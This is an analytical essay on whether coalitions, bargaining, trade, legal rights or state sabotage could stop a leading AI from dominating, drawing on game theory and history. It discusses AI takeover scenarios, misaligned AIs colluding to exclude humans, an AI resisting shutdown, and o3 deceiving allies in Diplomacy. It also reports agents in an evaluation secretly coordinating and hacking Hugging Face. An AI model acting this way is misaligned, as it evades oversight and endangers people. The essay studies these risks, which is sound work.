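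The same rules can show when followers would unite against a leader. In the last three cases below, the leader has a strength of 10 and faces three followers.

| Followers | Leader | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | all three agents |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | the leader alone |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 10 | the three followers |
| 3, 4 and 8 | 10 | the leader and the followers of strength 3 and 8 |
| 3, 4 and 6 | 10 | the three followers |

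Followers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 have 12 of the total 22, which is just enough to remove the leader. Afterwards they are in the same position as the three agents in the first example, so none of them is in danger from the others. The leader can't tempt any of them away, because it could remove any one or two of them as soon as they had helped it win, so the coalition holds.

Replacing the 5 with an 8 makes the followers stronger as a group but breaks up their coalition. Once the leader was gone, the 8 would have more than half of the remaining 15 and could remove the 3 and the 4, so they won't help it. The leader, the 8 and the 3 can form a self-enforcing coalition, and they remove the 4. (The leader, the 8 and the 4 could form one too, but the theory selects the coalition with the least total strength, because each member's share is then larger.)

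Acemoglu and colleagues point out that members of a ruling group may therefore want to reduce their own power. If the member with strength 8 gave up two units, the members with strengths 3 and 4 could safely join it against the leader, and its share of the survivors' combined strength would rise from 38% to 46%. Similarly, the second-strongest AI company might have to give chips or models to smaller rivals before they would trust it as an ally against the strongest.

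The theory assumes that every agent knows the others' strength and that a majority always wins without losses. Under these assumptions, small changes can reverse the result. The strengths of AI companies are hard to measure and change within months, so a partner that is safe today might be dangerous by next year. The restraint also depends on foresight, because short-sighted agents would help remove a rival without realizing that they would be next.

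### How often has balancing worked?

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and several other rulers who came close to dominating the continent. But scholars built the theory to explain Europe, so European cases can't show whether it applies elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight case studies from other times and places, including Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

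*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reported results that went against the theory. Lasting dominance by one state was a routine outcome, and where no state became dominant, balancing was seldom the main reason. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, which summarises a review of four books, concludes that the strong versions of the theory can't survive this kind of evidence. A weaker version might, if it is limited to the claim that states feel pressure to balance, not that a balance will result.

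Eight case studies are too few to give a reliable rate of success, and ancient states had to organise their alliances by messenger. But the cases do show that rivals don't always return to a balance of power. Millidge thinks that until the 17th or 18th century, revolts and divisions within empires did more to prevent world domination than coalitions did. This casts doubt on his forecast, because he also expects AIs to have far fewer internal divisions, so a coalition might be the only thing that could stop the leader.

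China before unification is the clearest case of failure. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, finds that balancing worked for more than three centuries. From 656 BC onwards, one state after another tried to dominate the system, and rivals or overexpansion stopped each one. Then Qin, a western state that had been weaker than the other great powers, conquered them all by 221 BC.

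Qin began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, gave land to peasants and taxed them heavily, and introduced universal conscription. In the 300 years before the reforms, it had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of them.

Other states allied in response to those 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that defeated Qin didn't do enough damage to stop its rise. The six other main states knew they could unite, and diplomats were urging them to by the 320s BC. But they were busy trying to take land from each other. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often attacked while they did.

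Side deals did much of the remaining damage to the alliances against Qin. In 312 BC Qin was still weaker than Chu and Qi, which were allies. It offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon Qi. He agreed, but Qin gave him only six. Furious, he launched two badly planned attacks on Qin. Qi did not help him, and he lost both, along with 600 *li* of his own land. In 247 BC an alliance led by a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance replaced it.

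The six states also had trouble recognising the leader. Qi looked like the greater threat for decades, and Qin caught up with it only in 288 BC. Four years later an alliance crushed Qi, which left Qin as the obvious danger, but by then its potential opponents were much weaker. The weaker agents could make the same mistake with AI if they judged their rivals by published models while the real leader kept its best one secret.

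Hui argues that the outcome depends on what both sides do, and doesn't claim that domination was inevitable in China or impossible in Europe. European rulers often relied on loans, mercenaries and the sale of public offices to fight their wars, which raised large armies quickly but weakened the state later. Qin's reforms let it grow stronger with each conquest. An AI that could use captured chips to run more copies of itself would resemble Qin more than Louis XIV's France.

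### What would be different for AIs?

Two programs could in principle read each other's code, whereas human allies have to guess at each other's intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a simple version, in which a program cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two such programs will cooperate, and neither owner can gain by secretly changing their program to cheat, because the other program would detect the change and stop cooperating.

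Rival AIs would not be exact copies, so they would have to work out how unfamiliar code would behave. Today's AIs are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from those numbers. Each AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code running on all its chips. A full inspection would reveal trade secrets and security flaws to a partner that might later become an enemy.

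AIs might also merge their goals. *Paths to singleton* gives an example in which the weaker of two AIs has 30% of their combined resources. The weaker AI might surrender if the stronger one changes itself to want to spend up to 30% of the total on the weaker one's goals. The stronger AI would then keep the bargain because it wanted to. Followers could do something similar by building a joint successor. Consensus-1, the AI that takes over in *AI 2027*, came from a merger like this between an American AI and a Chinese one.

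In the example with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker agents could merge and no longer have to fear each other. But that fear also protected the strongest agent, which would now face a single opponent with a strength of 7. A leader can merge too. If it has a strength of 10 and faces followers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, it needs only the weakest follower to have a majority. If shares were proportional to strength, that follower would get 25% of a merger with the other two followers and 23% of a merger with the leader, so the leader could win it over by offering slightly more than a proportional share. Binding agreements would therefore help whichever side used them first, which might not be the followers.

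Faster communication has a similar drawback. Millidge notes that people exchange only about one word per second, whereas the parts of an AI could exchange terabytes of internal data. Followers with a fast connection could agree on a response to an attack in seconds, while Chinese envoys took weeks. Barnett thinks the main difficulty in coordination is synchronising everyone's efforts without waste, and speed would help with that. But it wouldn't make rivals more honest, and the leader could make its secret offers just as quickly.

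AIs may also have more in common than states do. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals would coordinate so well that they count as a single agent. Barnett doubts this. Companies adapt their models in different ways after the initial training, and even exact copies might each want resources for themselves, as identical twins do. Similarity also wouldn't necessarily unite the weaker agents against the leader. If the leader and the followers' AIs came from the same original model, those AIs might have more in common with the leader than with their own owners.

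Joint policing would need less trust than a merger. Followers could agree to punish any AI that seized resources by force, including a member of the coalition. According to *Paths to singleton*, an attacker would then gain only if, before the others responded, it could seize enough to hold them off. A fast-growing leader would need a smaller head start to do this. Members would also have to keep some of their resources ready for war, which could make their partners nervous.

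### Would the strong combine against the weak?

The weaker agents may be left out of the coalition that holds together. Kokotajlo compares humans among rival AIs to the peoples that Europeans colonised. European powers fought each other constantly, but still divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America between them without much fighting. He imagines a Native American who expects the rules that keep the peace among Europeans to protect his people too, so long as they register as a nation and sign treaties, and says this man would have been "disastrously wrong".

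Kokotajlo sees an older pattern in which the stronger group coordinates in ways the weaker one didn't foresee, even though the stronger group's members haven't made peace with each other. Hunter-gatherers could gang up on a tiger, and farming societies could send thousands of soldiers after raiding hunter-gatherers. He expects AIs to find a way to exclude humans from whatever deal they reach, even if the AIs have different owners and goals, and perhaps even instructions to compete.

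The colonial analogy is a good reason to doubt that rivalry among AIs will automatically protect people, but it doesn't show that the weak always lose. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border. As long as humans controlled the AIs' chips and electricity, they would also be in a better position than colonised peoples were.

Barnett agrees that AIs will become good at coordinating, but he expects the ability to grow gradually. Current AIs can't merge, and he thinks AIs will coordinate only modestly better than humans when people hand over control of the world. He argues that if power became more concentrated as coordination improved, people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. Problems that arise only when coordination is nearly perfect would come later, and he would leave them to our smarter descendants.

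Gradual progress in AIs' ability to cooperate gives people time to respond only if they can see it and are willing to act. AIs that planned to work together against their owners would have a reason to hide how well they could cooperate. Companies may also want their agents to coordinate, because teams that work well together are worth more. Limiting that coordination would then mean giving up a useful product, possibly while competitors kept theirs.

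### What have AI agents done so far?

One large case of unplanned cooperation has already occurred. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, investigated and published its account in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

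Both Kokotajlo and Barnett could find support in this. Hundreds of agents worked together in a way their developer hadn't intended, and the attack had ended a week before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its agents had probably carried it out. But people discovered it, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents before they did anything close to a takeover.

The incident is much weaker evidence about a coalition of rivals. All the agents worked for one company and were taking part in the same evaluation, so they had little reason to compete. A follower that helps to stop a leader has to worry about losses, bribes and its partners' plans, and none of these seems to have troubled the 700. Their behaviour is better evidence of how well a leader's own copies might work together. Even in this group, about 500 agents didn't join, and we can't tell from that number alone whether they refused, saw no use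 in joining or were doing something else.

Copies of one model don't always cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of identical models play a game in which each agent could give up resources so that another received twice as much. Over several generations, new agents could learn from the most successful earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became much more cooperative than Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, and GPT-4o groups cooperated least. All three models are now old, so the ranking means little today, but the differences suggest that training affects whether copies cooperate. A company could presumably train its models to be good allies or bad ones.

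The board game *Diplomacy* more closely resembles a contest between rivals. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games online against people who didn't know it was an AI, and scored more than twice the human average. An AI can be very good at winning human allies, which would help a leading AI as much as the weaker agents trying to stop it.

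In June 2025 Alex Duffy, writing for the technology publication Every, described games of *Diplomacy* between language models from different companies. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. The coalition needed Claude Opus 4, Gemini's loyal ally, and o3 won it over by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then betrayed and eliminated Claude and won the game.

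This was a single game between models that newer ones have since overtaken, and its rules allowed only one winner, which encourages betrayal. The players still combined to stop the leader, as Millidge would expect, but the balance didn't last because one member of the coalition used the victory to take the leader's place. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, the weaker partner avoids Claude's mistake because agents look ahead to what their allies will do next.

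## Would the leader and the weaker agents fight, trade or strike a deal?

A leader that could defeat the followers might still prefer not to fight them. Strong countries usually trade with weaker ones instead of invading them, partly because they would lose more from an invasion than they gained. Whether a dominant AI would do the same depends on what it could seize, what it would lose in the fighting, and whether the followers could rely on its promises.

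### When does conquest pay?

According to *Paths to singleton*, a stronger agent gains by conquering a weaker one if the resources it expects to seize are worth more than the effort of seizing them plus any trade it gives up. Among humans, much of the weaker side's wealth is its people's ability to work. A conqueror can take land and machines, but killing people destroys their labor, and enslaved people resist and need guards. This lowers the return on conquest but has never fully protected the weaker side, since slave owners grew rich for centuries.

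An AI that can copy itself wouldn't need a conquered country's people, so it could gain more from conquest than from trade. Suppose a small country produces 100 a year, 30 from its land and machines and 70 from its people's skills. A stronger neighbour gains 25 a year by trading with it, and conquering it would cost the equivalent of 20 a year. If the neighbour can seize only the land and machines, it gains 30 a year but loses 45 (the 25 from trade plus the 20 for conquest), so it leaves the country alone. If the neighbour is an AI that can replace the people with copies of itself for 10 a year, it gains 90 and still loses only 45.

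The followers' own AIs would be just as easy to replace. The leader could run its copies on captured chips and use captured software as often as it liked. Followers might therefore design their chips and software to stop working if an enemy took them. In the example, sabotage that cut the AI's gain from 90 to 40 would make conquest a losing move. But sabotage deters only a leader that wants the resources, not one that attacks to get rid of a future rival.

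A weaker AI that specialises in fighting could rob a stronger one that has put everything into research and production. The stronger AI may have few defences, and shifting resources to defence takes time. All the AIs might be better off if none of them prepared for war, but the first to do so would have a large advantage, so each has a reason to start.

### The bargain that war destroys

Even when the leader would gain from conquest, it might gain more from a threat. It could demand most of what it would win in a war and spare both sides the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fail to reach such a deal, since war always brings losses and both sides would be better off agreeing to the likely result in advance.

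In his model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability p and take the whole prize. War would cost the leader c₁ and the follower c₂. The leader can therefore expect p − c₁ from fighting, and the follower 1 − p − c₂. Both prefer a peaceful split to war if the leader's share, x, satisfies

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

If the leader would win a war 90% of the time and each side's losses from fighting would equal 5% of what is at stake, both sides would do better with any split that gives the leader between 85% and 95%. The width of that range equals the two sides' combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both would prefer to fighting.

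This result requires that neither side likes gambling. Suppose both value a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. To be as well off as in a war, the leader would then need at least 92% and the follower at least 22%, which together exceed the whole prize. Fearon thought few heads of state had such tastes, with Hitler a possible exception. An AI might have them, as Bostrom pointed out when discussing who would use a decisive advantage. Two sides that like gambling could still avoid the losses of war by drawing lots with the same odds as the war, much as Mafia bosses have shared out building contracts by lottery, but the loser would have to give up everything without a fight.

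A deal also requires that the two sides can divide what they are competing for. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often prevents deals between states, because they can usually offer money or concessions on another issue. Control over the most capable AI looks harder to share than territory, but the AI's owners could still share its output or profits.

### Disagreements about who would win

A deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 5% of the prize. If the leader thinks it would win 90% of the time and the follower puts the leader's chance at 70%, the leader will insist on at least 85% of the prize and the follower will concede at most 75%. The leader could try to prove its strength, but doing so may weaken it. For example, if an AI revealed the security flaws it planned to exploit, the follower could repair them.

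Fearon describes the same difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, and they had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. The Russians refused concessions because they thought Japan was weak. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing that its army was good, since any country would say that. Explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

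Uncertainty about the follower's costs has a similar effect. Suppose both sides know that the leader would win 90% of the time, but the leader thinks war might cost the follower anything from 0 to 0.1, with every value equally likely. A higher demand gets the leader more if the follower accepts, but the follower is more likely to refuse. If war would cost the leader 0.05, its best demand is 92.5% of the prize, and the risk of war is 25%. If war would cost the leader only 0.01, its best demand is 94.5%, and the risk is 45%. A leader with a lower cost of war will therefore accept a higher risk of war, even though it would prefer a deal.

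### Promises that the leader would not keep

The two sides may fight even if they know everything about each other, because one of them would later have a reason to break any deal they made. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It could be severe with AI, because the balance of power might change quickly.

Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 95% chance from the next period onwards. The prize is worth 1 in every period, and each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, so having the whole prize forever is worth 20. A war causes each side a one-time loss of 0.05. In Fearon's model, the winner of a war decides how the prize is shared in all later periods, and the leader never concedes more than it must.

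| What the follower does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Fights now | 7.95 |
| Waits, and gets everything in the first period | 1.90 |
| Accepts 40% forever, if the leader keeps its word | 8.00 |

War gives the follower a 40% chance of holding the whole prize permanently, which is worth 20, so its expected payoff is 8 less the losses from fighting. If the follower waits, the most the leader can offer it now is the whole prize for one period, worth 1. After that, the leader is strong enough to concede only 4.75% of the prize each period, and those later concessions are worth a total of 0.90 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.90, so the follower fights. A permanent 60–40 split would be slightly better than war for both sides, but the follower knows that the leader would demand a new split once it had a 95% chance of winning.

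With these odds, the follower would fight even if war were very damaging, as long as the damage to it was no more than 7, which is over a third of everything at stake. A rise in the leader's odds from 60% to just 64% would also be enough to cause war, though a rise to 63% would not. If the rise to 95% took nine periods, the leader could keep the peace, but only by giving the follower nearly everything while the leader grew. Sudden growth is more dangerous because it leaves no time for such concessions.

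The follower here fears a bad peace, in which it expects to have to accept whatever the leader offers. It would fight to avoid this even if it were sure that the leader would never attack. Fearon sees this motive in Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army, although he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Followers that saw an AI getting further ahead would have a similar motive, and they might sabotage data centres instead of going to war. A leader that grew in secret would avoid this, because nobody would know that it was time to act.

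The leader could avoid a war if it can give away some of its strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. In the example, the leader would have to share enough chips or models to keep its chance of winning at about 63%. It would have to give up its hope of dominating, but it might prefer this to a war that it had a 40% chance of losing.

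A follower might be willing to surrender some of its data centres to the leader for the sake of peace, but the leader would then be stronger and could demand the rest. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin asked for a few small islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

A large advantage in striking first also makes promises hard to keep. If the leader would win 95% of the time by attacking first but only 80% of the time if the follower attacked first, the leader needs at least 90% of the prize to hold back, and the follower needs at least 15%. These shares total 105%, so no split can satisfy both. The Lag-Attack-Defence model describes an extreme case in which the outcome depends entirely on whether the attack comes before the defence is ready. Powell (2006) showed that the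 same mechanism operates in first strikes, preventive wars and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power undermines the terms agreed before it.

### Would a superintelligence trade with people?

In bargaining theory, the weak get a share because they can fight. Economists also expect the strong to deal with the weak because the weak can be useful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she saves $200 by hiring the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half hour the return would have taken her. The accountant has what economists call a comparative advantage in tax returns.

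Katja Grace's 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants* examines a comparison sometimes used to cast doubt on whether an AI would trade with humans. Ants could do many useful things for us, she argues, such as cleaning places we can't reach or driving other insects out of our houses. We don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we'd give them in return. A superintelligence could talk to people, so it might find plenty of uses for them.

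Grace is right that a big difference in ability doesn't rule out trade. But an AI might build its own "ants", small robots that do the same jobs without payment. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a worker's pay will cover food. Yudkowsky points to horses, which could still pull carts after the car arrived but were no longer worth feeding.

The theory of comparative advantage also compares trading with doing everything yourself, not with theft. Suppose hiring the people of a village saves an AI 5 units a year, while solar panels on the village's land would bring in 50. The AI is better off trading with the villagers than ignoring them, but even better off driving them out, unless doing so costs more than 45 a year.

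Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail if people used up whatever the AI was shortest of. An AI short of energy would want the energy that people live on. An AI short of chips, which people don't need to survive, might instead hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in energy or vaccines. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many, it would always have a better use for its chips than controlling repair robots, however clever it became. But making chips takes materials, energy and factories, so a shortage of chips might protect people only until the AI could turn their land and power stations into more chips.

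Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, that even an AI with the resources of the whole solar system would need a positive reason to leave the Earth its sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and the owner won't give you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. An AI with even one goal that it could always pursue further would likewise have a use for the last of the sunlight.

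The essay makes a good case that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would have no reason to spare them. Christiano has argued that an AI trained on human behaviour might care about people slightly, and that this could be enough when keeping them alive takes so little. Rich people do give away money to causes they care about only a little. The disagreement is therefore largely about what goals training will produce, and arguments about comparative advantage or the size of the Sun can't settle that.

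Barnett argues for compromise on different grounds. An AI whose goals differ from ours could usually get most of what it wanted by working, trading and negotiating within the law, without the losses and risk of a war. Hanson adds that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would weaken those laws, just as younger people who robbed the retired would then have to worry about their own savings. This protection could fail if the AIs were able to draw a clear line between humans and themselves, and Kokotajlo's colonial examples suggest that they might be.

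In Fearon's model, compromise can also be worth very little to the weaker side. If the leader has a 99% chance of winning and war would do each side damage equal to 5% of what they are dividing, any split that gives the leader more than 94% is better than war for both. That includes a split that gives the leader everything, because the weaker side would almost certainly lose the war and suffer the damage as well. An AI might agree to leave people 6%, which would be a huge fortune if AI had made the world thousands of times richer. But it could also get them to accept nothing. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest while humans can still do the AI serious damage.

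### Could legal rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose making compromise last by changing the law so that AIs can make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Their aim is to protect humans, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

They start from a game between humans and misaligned AIs. Today the law treats an AI as property. If the AI has the wrong goals, its owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. The state would side with the owner. In the game, an "attack" is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching an AI off counts as one. The payoffs are illustrative.

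| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein show that, with these payoffs, a right not to be deleted or retrained could prevent conflict. Humans would make the AIs work for them but treat them well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to the AIs, more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AIs 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Such rights also take from humans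 whatever they give to AIs, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw the rights later.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a small exchange like this. It couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the promise were broken. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could have gained by attacking, so peace becomes the better choice for both.

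This calculation values a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges can be worth 5,000. If gains lose 5% of their value each year, the two sides would need at least 84 exchanges a year to reach 5,000. An impatient AI, or one that expected humans to replace it soon, might prefer to attack.

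A more serious weakness is that the winner of a war gets a fixed 5,000, while the gains from trade keep growing. That makes sense if the loser's production ends with its defeat. But an AI that could replace the loser with copies of itself would keep producing after it won, so the payoff from war would grow too. Copying raised the same problem for the condition in *Paths to singleton*.

Even if peace is worth more than victory, each side needs to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to attack if the other attacks. The more trade is worth, the less trust each side needs. If the two sides choose only once and peace is worth 5,001 to each, a side should cooperate only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure,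 and at 10,000 only 17%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, as a public sign that humans intended to cooperate.

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating, since they could talk. He was less hopeful about cases where each side would most like to destroy the other by surprise. Repeated dealings don't help there, because a side that is destroyed can't punish the attacker later. Which case applies depends on whether trade with the weaker side is worth more to the stronger side than everything it could take.

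Studies of trade between people give the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In India, cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies all traded with others whose work they couldn't copy, and few of them could have destroyed the other side.

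The peace would also depend on neither side knowing when it would end. If both sides knew when humans would stop being useful, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the last exchange. Each would expect an attack then and so want to attack one exchange earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every exchange back to the first. Humans might not know the date, but an AI that could predict it better would have a dangerous advantage.

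Salib and Goldstein designed the proposal for AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but would run a real risk in a war. It does not cover an AI that could reliably defeat humanity, unless that AI still had something to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. A leader would need to do these things to get far ahead of everyone else. Legal rights might give an AI a reason to accept such limits, but somebody would still have to be strong enough to enforce the limits.

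### Deals between AIs, and who pays for them

AIs might be able to make promises that states and companies can't, by merging their goals. In the example of the leader whose chance of winning rises from 60% to 95%, the two AIs could build a successor that wanted to spend 60% of its resources on the leader's goals and 40% on the follower's. This would solve the commitment problem, because the successor would want to keep the bargain, whereas the leader alone would become too strong for the follower to enforce it.

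The follower would have to make the deal early, because it can ask for a 40% share only while it still has a 40% chance of winning. A leader that expected its own chance to reach 95% soon would try to delay the talks, and it could do so safely if the follower didn't notice how fast the leader was growing.

Both sides can also gain more from a merged goal than from dividing everything in the same proportion. If one AI cares mostly about the Earth and the other about distant galaxies, each can have nearly all of what it wants. Humans might hope for a deal like this, since they could live well on a tiny part of what a superintelligence could reach. But they would have to take part in the deal, and the bargaining model doesn't require two AIs to include them.

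*AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin criticised, is about a bargain that leaves humans out. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs do more and more of its research during 2027. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. In the autumn, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. In the worse of the two endings, the company keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

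The United States and China then build robot armies and come close to war. Their AIs, both misaligned by now, offer to negotiate a peace. Each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a new AI that the two design together and that is supposed to enforce the treaty. The deal prevents a war between the two countries, as both governments believe, but Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of the AIs that designed it. Neither of those AIs cared about people, so Consensus-1 has no reason to keep people alive once it no longer needs them.

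In the better ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and builds an aligned AI called Safer-4. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned, and it makes a similar deal with Safer-4, betraying its government in return for resources in space. The Americans do well because the AI negotiating for them shares their goals. The Chinese leadership loses power because its AI is misaligned, which is also why humanity loses everything in the other ending.

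The scenario is a story, so it can't show that AIs would make such deals. It assumes that the AIs could verify each other's goals, which nobody can do reliably with today's AIs, and that two governments would let the AIs design their own replacement without being able to check the result. But the motive is realistic, because two AIs that expected a destructive war would gain by settling, and they would have more to share between themselves if they gave less to anyone else. People who let AIs negotiate for them would need at least one that was on their side, or some way to block the deal until they understood it.

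## Could states combine to stop a leader before it dominates?

States have more ways to stop a dominant AI than companies do, because they have armies and spies and can cut off chip supplies. But they need to notice a leader getting ahead, act while they still can, and trust each other enough to act together. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

### The American nuclear monopoly

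Some Americans favoured preventive war, but their government seriously tried only the Baruch plan for a world authority.

The American nuclear advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned American bombing of 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't make the government surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had meanwhile cut its forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs.

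The Baruch plan failed partly because the Americans wanted to keep their bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted inspections. American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

The Soviet Union had several advantages that a state behind in AI might lack. It knew about the American lead because its spies had reported on the bomb before Hiroshima. It had time to catch up because the United States didn't attack, and it could restore the balance by itself, so it didn't have to trust an ally. An AI leader might keep its best model secret and move much faster. Having bombs also did little to speed up American research, whereas an advanced AI might speed up the research that extends its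 developer's lead.

The US nuclear monopoly shows that a leader may hesitate to attack a rival even when it expects to lose its advantage. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In both cases the leader considered striking a follower, whereas with AI the followers might have more reason to strike the leader.

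### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

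Rivals could begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, they could damage the data centres, in the extreme case with missiles.

Rivals would have a motive to stop the leading state's AI project whether or not it went well. Losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, while keeping control might give the leading state weapons that put the others at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by suddenly disabling their power grids, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to a decisive strategic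 advantage, so a nuclear-armed follower might stay safe for some time after it had lost the race in every other respect.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging a project is much easier than completing one. They expect this situation to be stable if no state dares to try for a monopoly. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside those centres.

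Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a follower to act first. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate, but a follower that waits until an AI leader has won may have nothing left to retaliate with. It therefore has to attack during the project, when it can't be sure the project would succeed.

Suppose the follower would lose 100 units if the leader dominated and 100 if there were a war. Sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of causing a war. If the leader would otherwise have a 20% chance of dominating, sabotage reduces the follower's expected loss from domination by 10 but adds an expected loss of 10 from war. The follower should therefore sabotage the project only if it thinks the leader's chance is above 20%. But if the leader protects its project so well that sabotage works only 10% of the time, sabotage is no better than doing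 nothing, even when the follower is certain that the leader will dominate. The follower therefore has to act after it becomes sufficiently alarmed but before the project becomes too hard to stop.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use roughly indicates how many chips it holds, but neither shows how capable the AI is or whether it has begun to improve itself. Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, took a week to find out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

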